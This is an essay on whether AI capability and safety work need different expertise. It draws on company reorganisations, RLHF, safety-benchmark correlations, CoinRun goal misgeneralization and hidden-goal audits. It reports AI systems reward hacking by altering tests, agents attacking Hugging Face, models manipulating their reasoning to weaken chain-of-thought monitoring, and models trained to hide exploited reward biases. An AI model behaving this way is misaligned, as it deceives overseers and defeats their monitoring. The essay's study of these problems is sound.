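# Whether making AI capable and making it safe take different expertise, and who should do safety work in companies

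## What counts as capability work, safety work and expertise

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), hire people to do both capability work and safety work. Capability work is research and engineering meant to make an AI system do more things or do them better. Safety work is any work meant to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes both stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice and keeping a much more powerful future system under human control. People inside and outside these companies disagree about whether the two take different expertise and who should do the safety work.

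The disagreement became pressing in 2026, when companies sped up training and reorganised the teams meant to check the results. In July OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, and WIRED reported that chief research officer Mark Chen cited faster training and shorter release cycles in a staff memo. At the end of November Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

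People usually distinguish capability work from safety work by its purpose. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay written mainly for capability researchers, with references up to 2024, defines capability work as enhancing and expanding what AI systems can do, and alignment work as ensuring that they are safe, reliable and in line with human values. But the purpose of someone's work doesn't tell you what tasks they do, and the essay's main point is that many projects serve both purposes at once. The essay also defines alignment very broadly. A narrower and more useful definition is getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A model that did this perfectly could still help a user who intends to poison someone, so safety work has to include more than alignment.

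### One model, from training data to daily use

An imaginary company has one language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In pre-training, software runs the model through an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Capability staff choose and clean the text, design the network and keep thousands of chips running. Their method is fairly dependable. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* reports that in 2019 several members of its future founding team showed that models get predictably smarter as they grow and train on more data.

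Safety staff have work at this stage too. They remove personal information from the training text and search it for passages that attackers have planted to corrupt the model. They may also add text with human ratings and measure whether the finished model resists manipulation better, which *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists as an open question. Some of the work comes before training starts. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to tighten its safeguards, according to Mathur, and it now assesses major algorithmic advances for safety, and for how well people can monitor the resulting model, before using them in training.

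The pre-trained model can continue a text but doesn't yet reliably answer questions or complete tasks, so companies give it post-training. Capability staff show the model worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Safety staff use the same methods (including reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score derives from people's judgements) to make the model refuse dangerous requests. They also look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the test that its code was supposed to pass. The two jobs are very close here, because repairing a badly written test makes the model both a better programmer and less likely to cheat.

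To evaluate a model, capability staff run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and compare it with the previous model and with competitors' models. Safety staff test for dangerous abilities and do red teaming, which means trying to make the model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Both groups write tasks and score answers, so their skills overlap a good deal. But a benchmark score is mostly an average over ordinary attempts, while red-teamers look for the worst thing a patient attacker could get out of the model.

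At release, capability staff make the model cheaper and faster to run, while safety staff build filters around it and assemble the evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use. Someone then has to decide whether to release it. Companies use new models internally before launching them publicly, so the internal release matters too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require risk assessments when training starts and again when internal use starts. Lifland (2026) quotes and supports this proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

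Once people use the model every day, capability staff study the tasks it fails and use them to develop the next version. Safety staff watch for misuse, and for agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) that go beyond their assigned task. Some of this checking also covers every earlier stage. In November 2026, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, began work inside OpenAI to check four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists them: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that hard testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

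The line between capability and safety work now has practical consequences. Anthropic says it will experiment with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which nobody may use the model for research on making future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety research are exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic therefore has to classify projects as capability or safety work, including projects like the repaired test, which are both.

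### The kinds of safety work

Alignment work, in the narrow sense, mostly requires knowing how training produces behaviour. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers slightly prefer the ones that agree with them, training on those ratings produces a model that flatters. To fix this, someone has to work out how the ratings, the scoring software and the training method combined to produce flattery, then change one of them without losing the benefits of the others.

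Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give somebody the means to do large-scale harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If a model gives fluent, confident advice on growing a virus, the evaluator has to judge whether it includes the step at which beginners usually fail and gets that step right. Someone with years of laboratory experience can often tell, but someone who has spent those years training neural networks usually can't. OpenAI told The Next Web that it has research leaders across cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

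Ethics and societal-harm work, which companies often call responsible AI, deals with harm to people and groups, including discrimination, exclusion and damage to mental health. For example, an employer might use a model that keeps ranking older job applicants near the bottom. No attacker is involved, and the model may be doing just what the employer asked. To judge whether the ranking is unfair, someone has to choose the right comparison between age groups, know what employment law forbids, and understand how employers treat older applicants in practice. A good machine-learning engineer could do the calculations quickly but still choose the wrong comparison.

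Security means protecting the company's models, data and computers from theft and tampering. An intruder might get in through outside software that the training code relies on, then copy the model's weights. Stopping that takes knowledge of how break-ins work. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. People sometimes confuse security with the cyber part of dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures how well the model could break into other people's computers.

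Companies have tended to give these jobs to different teams. According to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division that year with three groups: Safety Systems for safe deployment, Superalignment for systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness for assessing models. By 2026 it also had a head of ethics, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of both that person and the head of safety systems. Separate posts are weak evidence that the jobs need different expertise, since a company may split a job because it is too big for one manager. The examples are better evidence, and they suggest that the answer depends on the kind of safety work. An alignment researcher may share nearly all of a capability researcher's toolkit, while a virologist shares hardly any of it.

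### Three questions that people run together

Expertise is knowledge, practised skill and judgement in a field. It differs from a person's mandate, which is what a company tells them to achieve and rewards them for, and from their authority, which is their power to change, delay or stop a training run or a release. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back. The first two take expertise, while holding a model back takes authority and a reason to use it, which study can't provide.

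Independence is the degree to which the people who judge a system's safety do not answer to the people who gain from its release. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI has more independence than an employee but less than an inspector with legal powers would have. Its members work for a different organisation and will publish their own reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it by other means.

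The claim that "safety work needs its own experts" covers three questions: whether safety and capability work need different skills, whether different people should do them, and whether those people should report to different managers.

Whether capability work and safety work take different skills is a separate question from whether different people should do them. Some people have both sets of skills, though they are rare. A researcher who trained as a virologist and later learned machine learning, for example, could help build a model and then test it for biological risk. There can also be reasons to use different people for work that takes the same skills. The accountant who keeps a company's books and the accountant who audits them may have passed the same exams, but shareholders still want two accountants because people are poor at finding their own mistakes and have reasons not to look.

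Separate safety and research teams can also share a manager. After OpenAI's July reorganisation, the safety systems team kept its own head, Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches, while critics say that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Both arguments are about reporting lines, and neither depends on whether Jain's staff know anything that Glaese's other researchers don't.

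If safety staff and capability staff should have different managers, then they should be different people, except for the occasional employee who reports to two managers. But this doesn't settle whether they need different skills.

### The engineer who changes teams

Suppose an engineer has spent three years on a company's reinforcement-learning team, where her job is to raise the model's score on programming tasks. One Monday she moves to the safety team with no new training, and her job becomes finding out when the model cheats on those same tasks.

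Her mandate has changed, and her rewards ought to change with it, since finding a flaw now counts as a success, when last week it would have counted as a delay. If the company still awards bonuses for launches, her mandate has changed only on paper. Her authority may also have grown, depending on whether her new post gives her a say over releases or only the right to write a report. She has gained independence only if her new manager does not stand to benefit from the release.

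She knows the same things she knew on Friday. She reads the same code and has the same feel for where scoring software is weak. She also has the same gaps, so if the safety team hands her a page of advice about viruses, she can judge it no better than before.

Suppose that in her first two weeks she finds forty cases of cheating that she had overlooked for three years. She has no new expertise, so she could have found them earlier if looking had been her job. But if she can't do the work on viruses, changing her job doesn't solve the problem, and the company needs either a virologist or an engineer who can spend a few years learning virology. This comparison works only soon after her move, because she will learn on the job.

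Anthropic has done something like the first half of this. Before the larger transfer, it had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (the running of finished models), to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The move is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect technical skill to carry over to such work, but not that it does. It also provides little evidence about judging biological risk or discrimination.

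People also move out of safety work. In 2024 OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team, to a different research role, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A later head of the team, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern in a group working on healthcare applications, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Both men still knew whatever they had learned about catastrophic risk, but working on it was no longer their main job.

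The reverse case is a specialist who has the knowledge but no authority. A company hires a virologist to test its model, and she writes a clear memo reporting that it gives beginners help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Someone else sets the release date. If that person doesn't read the memo or doesn't trust it, the model goes out as if the company had never hired her. More expertise would improve her memo and might make it more persuasive, but it wouldn't give her the power to hold back the release.

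Something like this may have happened to Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He was the company's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes it fired him for this. OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in the decision and cites a "significant breach of trust", according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). The public record doesn't settle which account is right. In both accounts, Korbak could raise a concern about monitoring, but it was up to other people whether to act on it.

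## The argument that alignment is a job for machine-learning experts

If an alignment researcher shares nearly all of a capability researcher's toolkit, a company might as well give alignment to the people who already build its models. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Safety is a property of a working system, so making a system safe is part of making it work.
2. The methods that make an AI system safe are machine-learning methods.
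3. The people who know the most advanced models best will apply those methods best.
4. Therefore capability experts should do alignment.

Few people make all four arguments together. The arguments come from remarks that different people made for different purposes, and some of those people would reject the conclusion.

### Bridges and jet engines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began pointing out in the mid-2010s that civil engineers have no separate field for bridges that don't fall down, because making a bridge stand up is part of building it. By the same reasoning, people whose AI system pursues the wrong goal have built it badly. Russell still reasons this way, and wants developers to have to prove a system safe before they release it, much as a building has to pass inspection before it opens.

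But Russell's remark doesn't show that today's AI researchers are prepared for safety work in the way civil engineers are, who learn as students how bridges fail. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that AI researchers have been wrong to build on machines that pursue fixed goals, and should switch to machines that stay unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. He has also said that computer science students need to understand more than their technical discipline, because some AI systems, unlike bridges, may think or take part in a democracy. He treats safety as part of AI research, but doesn't claim that capability researchers already know enough to provide it.

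In June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a press event in Paris that people who worried about the safety of future AI were like someone asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). Nobody had a working turbojet then. He thought the public could trust experts to keep AI safe when the time came. In Time's *Yann LeCun*, he says almost anyone can imagine a turbojet blowing up, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise".

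Engineers learned to make jets reliable partly by studying crashes, and Time's editors added a note about this trial and error to the magazine's interview with LeCun. People can learn that way only if they survive the failures and keep control of the machine. LeCun answered that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that developers wouldn't build a system they realised was unsafe. That works only if somebody notices the danger in time and has the authority to stop, and technical skill doesn't guarantee either.

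The comparison is also a weaker argument for relying on today's capability experts than it seems. In 2023 LeCun expected machines smarter than people to be many years off, and he didn't think language models were powerful enough to be a threat. He trusted the experts who would build some later design. Expertise in today's systems may not carry over to that design, just as knowing propeller aircraft very well wouldn't have made someone an expert on jets.

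### A machine-learning problem

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) described aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, as "fundamentally a machine learning problem". It announced a team that would try to solve the problem within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured, and urged successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, repeated the appeal that month on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

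OpenAI's claim covered only alignment. It pointed to its other teams for misuse, discrimination, disinformation and overreliance, and said it was consulting experts from several disciplines on the wider social problems.

OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but its chief scientist still holds roughly the original view. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. Many of the problems look like old machine-learning problems. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists learning from a small number of human preferences, removing knowledge from a trained model, and keeping behaviour good in situations unlike the training data.

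Pachocki's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind presented it in 2017 as a way to teach a machine goals that nobody could write down as a formula, such as making a simulated robot do a convincing backflip. With a language model, RLHF works in three steps.

Suppose a user asks whether two painkillers are safe to take together. The model writes several answers, and a paid rater picks the better answer from each pair. People are usually more consistent at choosing between two answers than at scoring each out of ten.

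**The reward model.** Engineers train a second neural network to predict the raters' choices. It takes a question and an answer and produces a number, *r*. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 73%. If the rater picks B, the training software adjusts the network so that A's score falls a little and B's rises.

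**Optimisation with a penalty.** The language model now goes through reinforcement learning on new questions, with the reward model supplying the scores, so no person has to read the answers. But the reward model is only reliable for answers fairly similar to those the raters saw, and a language model that trains against it for long enough finds strange text that it overrates. So engineers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the training software tries to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

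$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets how large the penalty for drift is. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made 1,000 times more likely loses about 0.7 points.

RLHF was also good for business. In 2022 OpenAI compared its InstructGPT models, which were trained with RLHF, with GPT-3, which wasn't. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This didn't mean that the smaller model knew more, since GPT-3 often continued a user's text when the user wanted an answer. InstructGPT had also learned from worked examples, so RLHF wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. Still, a method devised for alignment had done more for users than a hundredfold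 increase in size. According to IBM's *What is superalignment?*, OpenAI made RLHF its main method for aligning the models behind ChatGPT.

RLHF is therefore good evidence that some alignment work is machine-learning work. The weak point is the first step, in which a person rates the model's answers. If the rater doesn't know pharmacology, she may prefer a confident but wrong answer about painkillers. The reward model then learns her mistake, and better optimisation only makes the language model repeat it more fluently. A defender of the argument can reply that the engineers should hire a pharmacist as a rater. That's sensible, but somebody has to realise that the question needs a pharmacist, and the pharmacist's expertise comes from outside machine learning.

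OpenAI also said in its announcement that RLHF would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. It proposed to solve this with more machine learning, using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems and eventually building an automated alignment researcher. The critic thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the money and the focus but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

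Three years later Pachocki describes a similar weakness in current practice. Companies now usually have an AI grade a model's behaviour against written principles, which he says works well on average but can be brittle. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking the spirit of other rules they had learned. Because no satisfactory theory explains how models carry lessons over to new situations, he thinks being able to check alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves. Checking still takes machine-learning expertise, but it also takes the habit of looking for ways a method could fail, which people who know how to run RLHF may not have.

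### What safety benchmarks measure

If safety were simply part of good machine learning, the most capable models should also score best on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks whether they do. The title is their word for passing off ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

They first needed a single measure of capability, so they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differs most between models. This combination, called the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Each model's value on it is its capability score. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored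 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then compared two rankings of the models, one by capability score and one by safety score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings match, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. In the results below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

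| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
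| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked how capable the model was. On some of the others, more capable models scored worse because their answers flattered users more and showed more knowledge of weapons.

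The choice of calibration measure can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Root mean squared calibration error, a common measure of this, had only a 20.1% correlation with language models' accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation because it also rewards correct answers. A company could therefore report a bigger model's Brier score as progress in honesty about uncertainty when the model had only learned more facts.

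The choice of benchmarks deserves some scepticism too. Researchers use QuALITY, a reading test, in oversight experiments to test whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers out of a strong model. High raw scores on it were never good evidence of oversight, so its 88.8% figure is more a sign of careless use of the benchmark than evidence about oversight research.

Later work has mostly supported the finding that the link between capability and safety varies from test to test. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to take harmful actions when acting as agents, and found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between their safety and their rating on a popular public leaderboard. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which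 gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test. The study was exploratory and its sample was small, and an apparent early trade-off between two benchmarks across seven models disappeared when eighteen were tested.

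Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons by number of benchmarks, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. Refusal was an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general ability didn't explain the pattern. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three separate abilities fit the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks much better than one did.

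These findings are about models, and they don't show what expertise people need. A model's capability predicts its biosecurity score very well (more capable models are less safe by this measure), yet writing the questions still takes a biologist. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't automatically improve with capability, but the engineers who improve it may do so by retraining the model, which is about as close to capability work as safety work gets. Even if models had three separate abilities, that wouldn't show that companies need three kinds of expert.

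A high correlation doesn't even show that capability experts should take over that part of safety. If a problem shrinks whenever models improve, perhaps nobody needs to work on it specifically. Ren and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, and advise safety researchers to move to problems that will remain or get worse as models grow.

### Knowing the newest models

*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, gives the fullest defence of the claim that people who know the most advanced models will do alignment best. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how a method changes as models grow. It added that outside access to a finished model isn't enough for research on the model's internal workings or on how training changes it. Its staff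 transfers in 2026 suggest that it still believes much of this.

A practical reason to give alignment work to machine-learning experts is that the people who build the models are the first to hear about changes that affect it. A researcher who works out how one model represents ideas may have to start again when the company changes the network's design, and a model that accepts longer documents gives attackers new places to hide instructions, as *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* points out.

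The history of chain-of-thought monitoring is a better example, because capability researchers saw that their own invention could be used for safety. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs of trouble. Pachocki says OpenAI understood the value of this while it was developing such models. If training punished bad thoughts, the model might learn to hide them, so OpenAI tried not to train on the reasoning itself. It also designed its first reasoning product to hide the reasoning from users, partly to protect the reasoning from such training.

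By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. It takes close knowledge of training to see why this is happening. But two of the three causes are improvements in the models' abilities, so the expertise that helped create this safety method also helped weaken it.

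A sceptic can also argue that much of insiders' advantage comes from access, which a company could give to someone else. Apollo's evaluators needed OpenAI's permission to work inside the company but didn't need to have built its models. The reply is that access is of little use without experience, since a newcomer may not notice that a training result is odd. Both points seem right, and they support hiring people with machine-learning experience more than they support using the people who trained the particular model.

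Anthropic's essay also divides alignment into two kinds of work. "Alignment capabilities" means developing methods such as RLHF, and "alignment science" means testing whether the methods work and where they break. The essay compares alignment science to a red team. The balance between the two kinds of work depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, people who are good at improving models could do most of the remaining work. If alignment is close to impossible, Anthropic says the task is to build a very strong case for halting development. That would still take machine-learning skill, but the people doing it would be trying to show that their colleagues' project should stop.

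### When alignment work speeds up capability

The overlap in skills also worries people who care about safety, because an alignment expert may end up making models more capable. RLHF is the usual example. A less obvious worry is that partial fixes could speed up the release of a dangerous product. For example, a household robot that often injures people won't sell, so its maker keeps working on it. If safety researchers fix the frequent, visible failures but leave a rare, catastrophic one, the maker may release the robot sooner.

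Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that research on large models could accelerate dangerous technology, but argued that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It also defended RLHF as real safety research because later methods depended on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from an AI's feedback based on written principles. Anthropic added that other companies have a reason to invest in alignment if it makes products more valuable.

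Critics doubted that Anthropic would maintain the balance. In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it doesn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom gain from going faster. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier, then released models that Anthropic described as advancing it. The reply that others would have made the same advances anyway is hard to test, because we can't observe how AI would have developed after 2022 without RLHF.

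A more careful reply is to choose work that improves safety more than it improves capability, an approach called differential development. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an online textbook, recommends it, and Ren and colleagues want researchers to measure it. RLHF may not meet this standard. It made models more useful as well as more polite, and scores on human-preference benchmarks, the ones closest to its purpose, are among those that can be predicted well from a model's capability.

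Differential development is also harder for people who come from capability work. They are used to projects that raise a benchmark score, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* says that many find such work more fun and more tangible. On a safety team, they may well choose the safety problems that look most like their old ones. Their colleagues may not notice, because people tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, a habit Ren et al. complain about.

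## The argument that alignment needs skills capability work does not teach

If former capability researchers pick safety problems that resemble their old ones, that does little harm as long as every serious safety problem sooner or later produces a bad test result. Some people think many of them won't, and so want alignment researchers to have a further skill. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

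1. Most capability failures lower a score, so people can find and fix them by trial and error.
2. Some alignment failures lower no score, or lower it only when it is too late.
3. Finding those failures in advance takes a distinct skill.
4. Capability work neither selects people for this skill nor trains them in it.
5. Therefore capability expertise isn't enough for alignment.

Someone who accepts all of this can still think that alignment research takes a great deal of machine learning, because the claim is only that it takes other skills too.

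### The agent that ran to the right

CoinRun is a computer game that researchers created to test how well AI agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent became good at getting there, and an engineer who tested it on a thousand new levels of the same kind would have seen the same good results.

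Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it often ran straight past the coin. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to get the coin. On the original levels, both goals lead to the same moves and score, so no further testing on those levels could have told them apart. The researchers counted this separately from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

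Even with the coin moved, the score is easy to misread. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent beat it by only 3.63%. Presumably an agent running to the right bumps into many coins. Someone who saw only a score below 60% might conclude the agent was mediocre at finding coins, when it wasn't looking for them.

The repair was ordinary machine learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coins spread over the last fifth of each level during training, and the agent learned to get the coin wherever it was. It was harder to suspect that the coin's position mattered, which the game's designers had missed even though they were trying to measure generalisation.

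CoinRun is good evidence that a model can pass every test its makers thought of and still have the wrong goal. It is weaker evidence that safety work needs a separate profession, since the people who moved the coin were machine-learning researchers too. The problem is harder with a large language model because nobody has a list of what to vary in testing. A model that behaves well only when someone is checking will give the same answers in every check as a model that behaves well in general.

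The remaining failures are those that show up too late. In 2023 and early 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR.AI. One of them, Noah Siegel, expected developers to treat AI like early aircraft, which crashed and did damage but were worth it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) gives the reply that an error in the first artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, could cause a disaster everywhere at once. How much this matters depends on whether smaller failures come first and whether developers learn from them.

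### The security mindset

The missing skill is usually called the security mindset, a term from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer, who would then send the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier, a security expert, was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address. He argues that good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, and that engineers don't naturally think about how to make them fail, as security requires.

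Some of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One said he had been assigned Henry Petroski's book on the subject, *To Engineer Is Human*, in his first year of university. The best answer came from another reader, Pat Cahalan, who said that engineers mostly study failures nobody intended, such as those caused by floods or lightning, while security professionals study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that in practice the engineer is often the better person to listen to, because accidents are much more common than attacks.

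So it matters whether a badly trained AI is more like a flood or more like a burglar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of alignment, took up the question in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

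$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}$$

Testing a billion random inputs a second would not turn up a bad one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program and looks for a bad input may well find one. Yudkowsky says the search is what matters, and the searcher doesn't have to be an enemy. Reinforcement learning is also a search, and it can find tricks that would almost never turn up by accident.

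Yudkowsky then divides the mindset into two parts. The first, "ordinary paranoia", means imagining attacks and blocking them. For example, a programmer worries that someone will read the file of users' passwords, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. She could encrypt that key too and hide a second one, and so on up to seven keys, but an attacker who can bypass her software and read the disk directly can probably read them all.

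The deeper part is finding and removing the assumption that all these defences share. Here the assumption is that nobody can read the disk. The standard solution is to store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file can't log in with the hashes. He can still try to guess weak passwords, so the programmer adds further defences, but she no longer relies on the file staying secret.

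Ordinary paranoia would lead engineers to design CoinRun levels with more enemies and nastier obstacles. The deeper habit would be to list every assumption behind their confidence in the agent and notice that "the coin is at the end" is one of them. In Yudkowsky's own AI example, someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve dangerously fast overnight. He replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess, because the system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval, so that its speed doesn't matter.

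He also borrows a point from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post about oddities that do no visible damage. Companies used to send emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. A man registered it and began to receive their bounced mail, including some bank statements. He argues that developers should also take an odd but harmless result in a training run seriously, because it means they are wrong about something.

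All this is persuasive that the habit is valuable, but less persuasive that it is one distinct skill. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) notes that the term has no common definition. Based on interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals, it concludes that the mindset consists of watching for anomalies, digging into them to find flaws, and judging whether a flaw matters in context. These develop in different ways. Everyone interviewed already identified strongly with the mindset, so the study shows how such people see themselves, not whether they find more flaws than other engineers. Managers who want to put one of these people on every team should probably know that some of them also mentioned strained relationships and tension at work.

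### Hunting for a planted goal

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment from the same year that came closer to testing whether people can find a hidden goal. A red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model and not to reveal this. Other teams then had to work out what was wrong with the model. They could test its behaviour, examine its internal workings with specialised tools, or search its training data.

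Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed was the one without access to the training data. One failure isn't much evidence, but it suggests that access mattered a lot. The experiment didn't test whether people with a security mindset would have done better than other machine-learning researchers, because the teams differed in what they had access to, not in how they had learned to think. They also knew there was something to find, whereas in CoinRun the hard part was suspecting a problem in the first place.

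*AuditBench* (2026) has since turned this kind of hunt into a benchmark. It collects models with many different hidden behaviours and compares the tools that auditors use on them. The models were trained not to reveal these behaviours when asked directly, because that would make them too easy to catch. The benchmark somewhat weakens the distinct-skill argument, because once a hidden failure has a benchmark, capability researchers can work on it with methods they already know. But people thought of and planted every behaviour in the collection, so a tool that finds them all might still miss a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

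### What safety teams hire for

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on attackers or hidden goals. In a field without settled methods, choosing the problem and stating it well is itself a skill. A capability researcher often starts with a metric to improve, but a researcher who wants a model to be honest must first decide what to measure, such as false statements or statements that conflict with what the model internally represents as true. Each choice leads to different experiments, and it may take years to learn which was useful.

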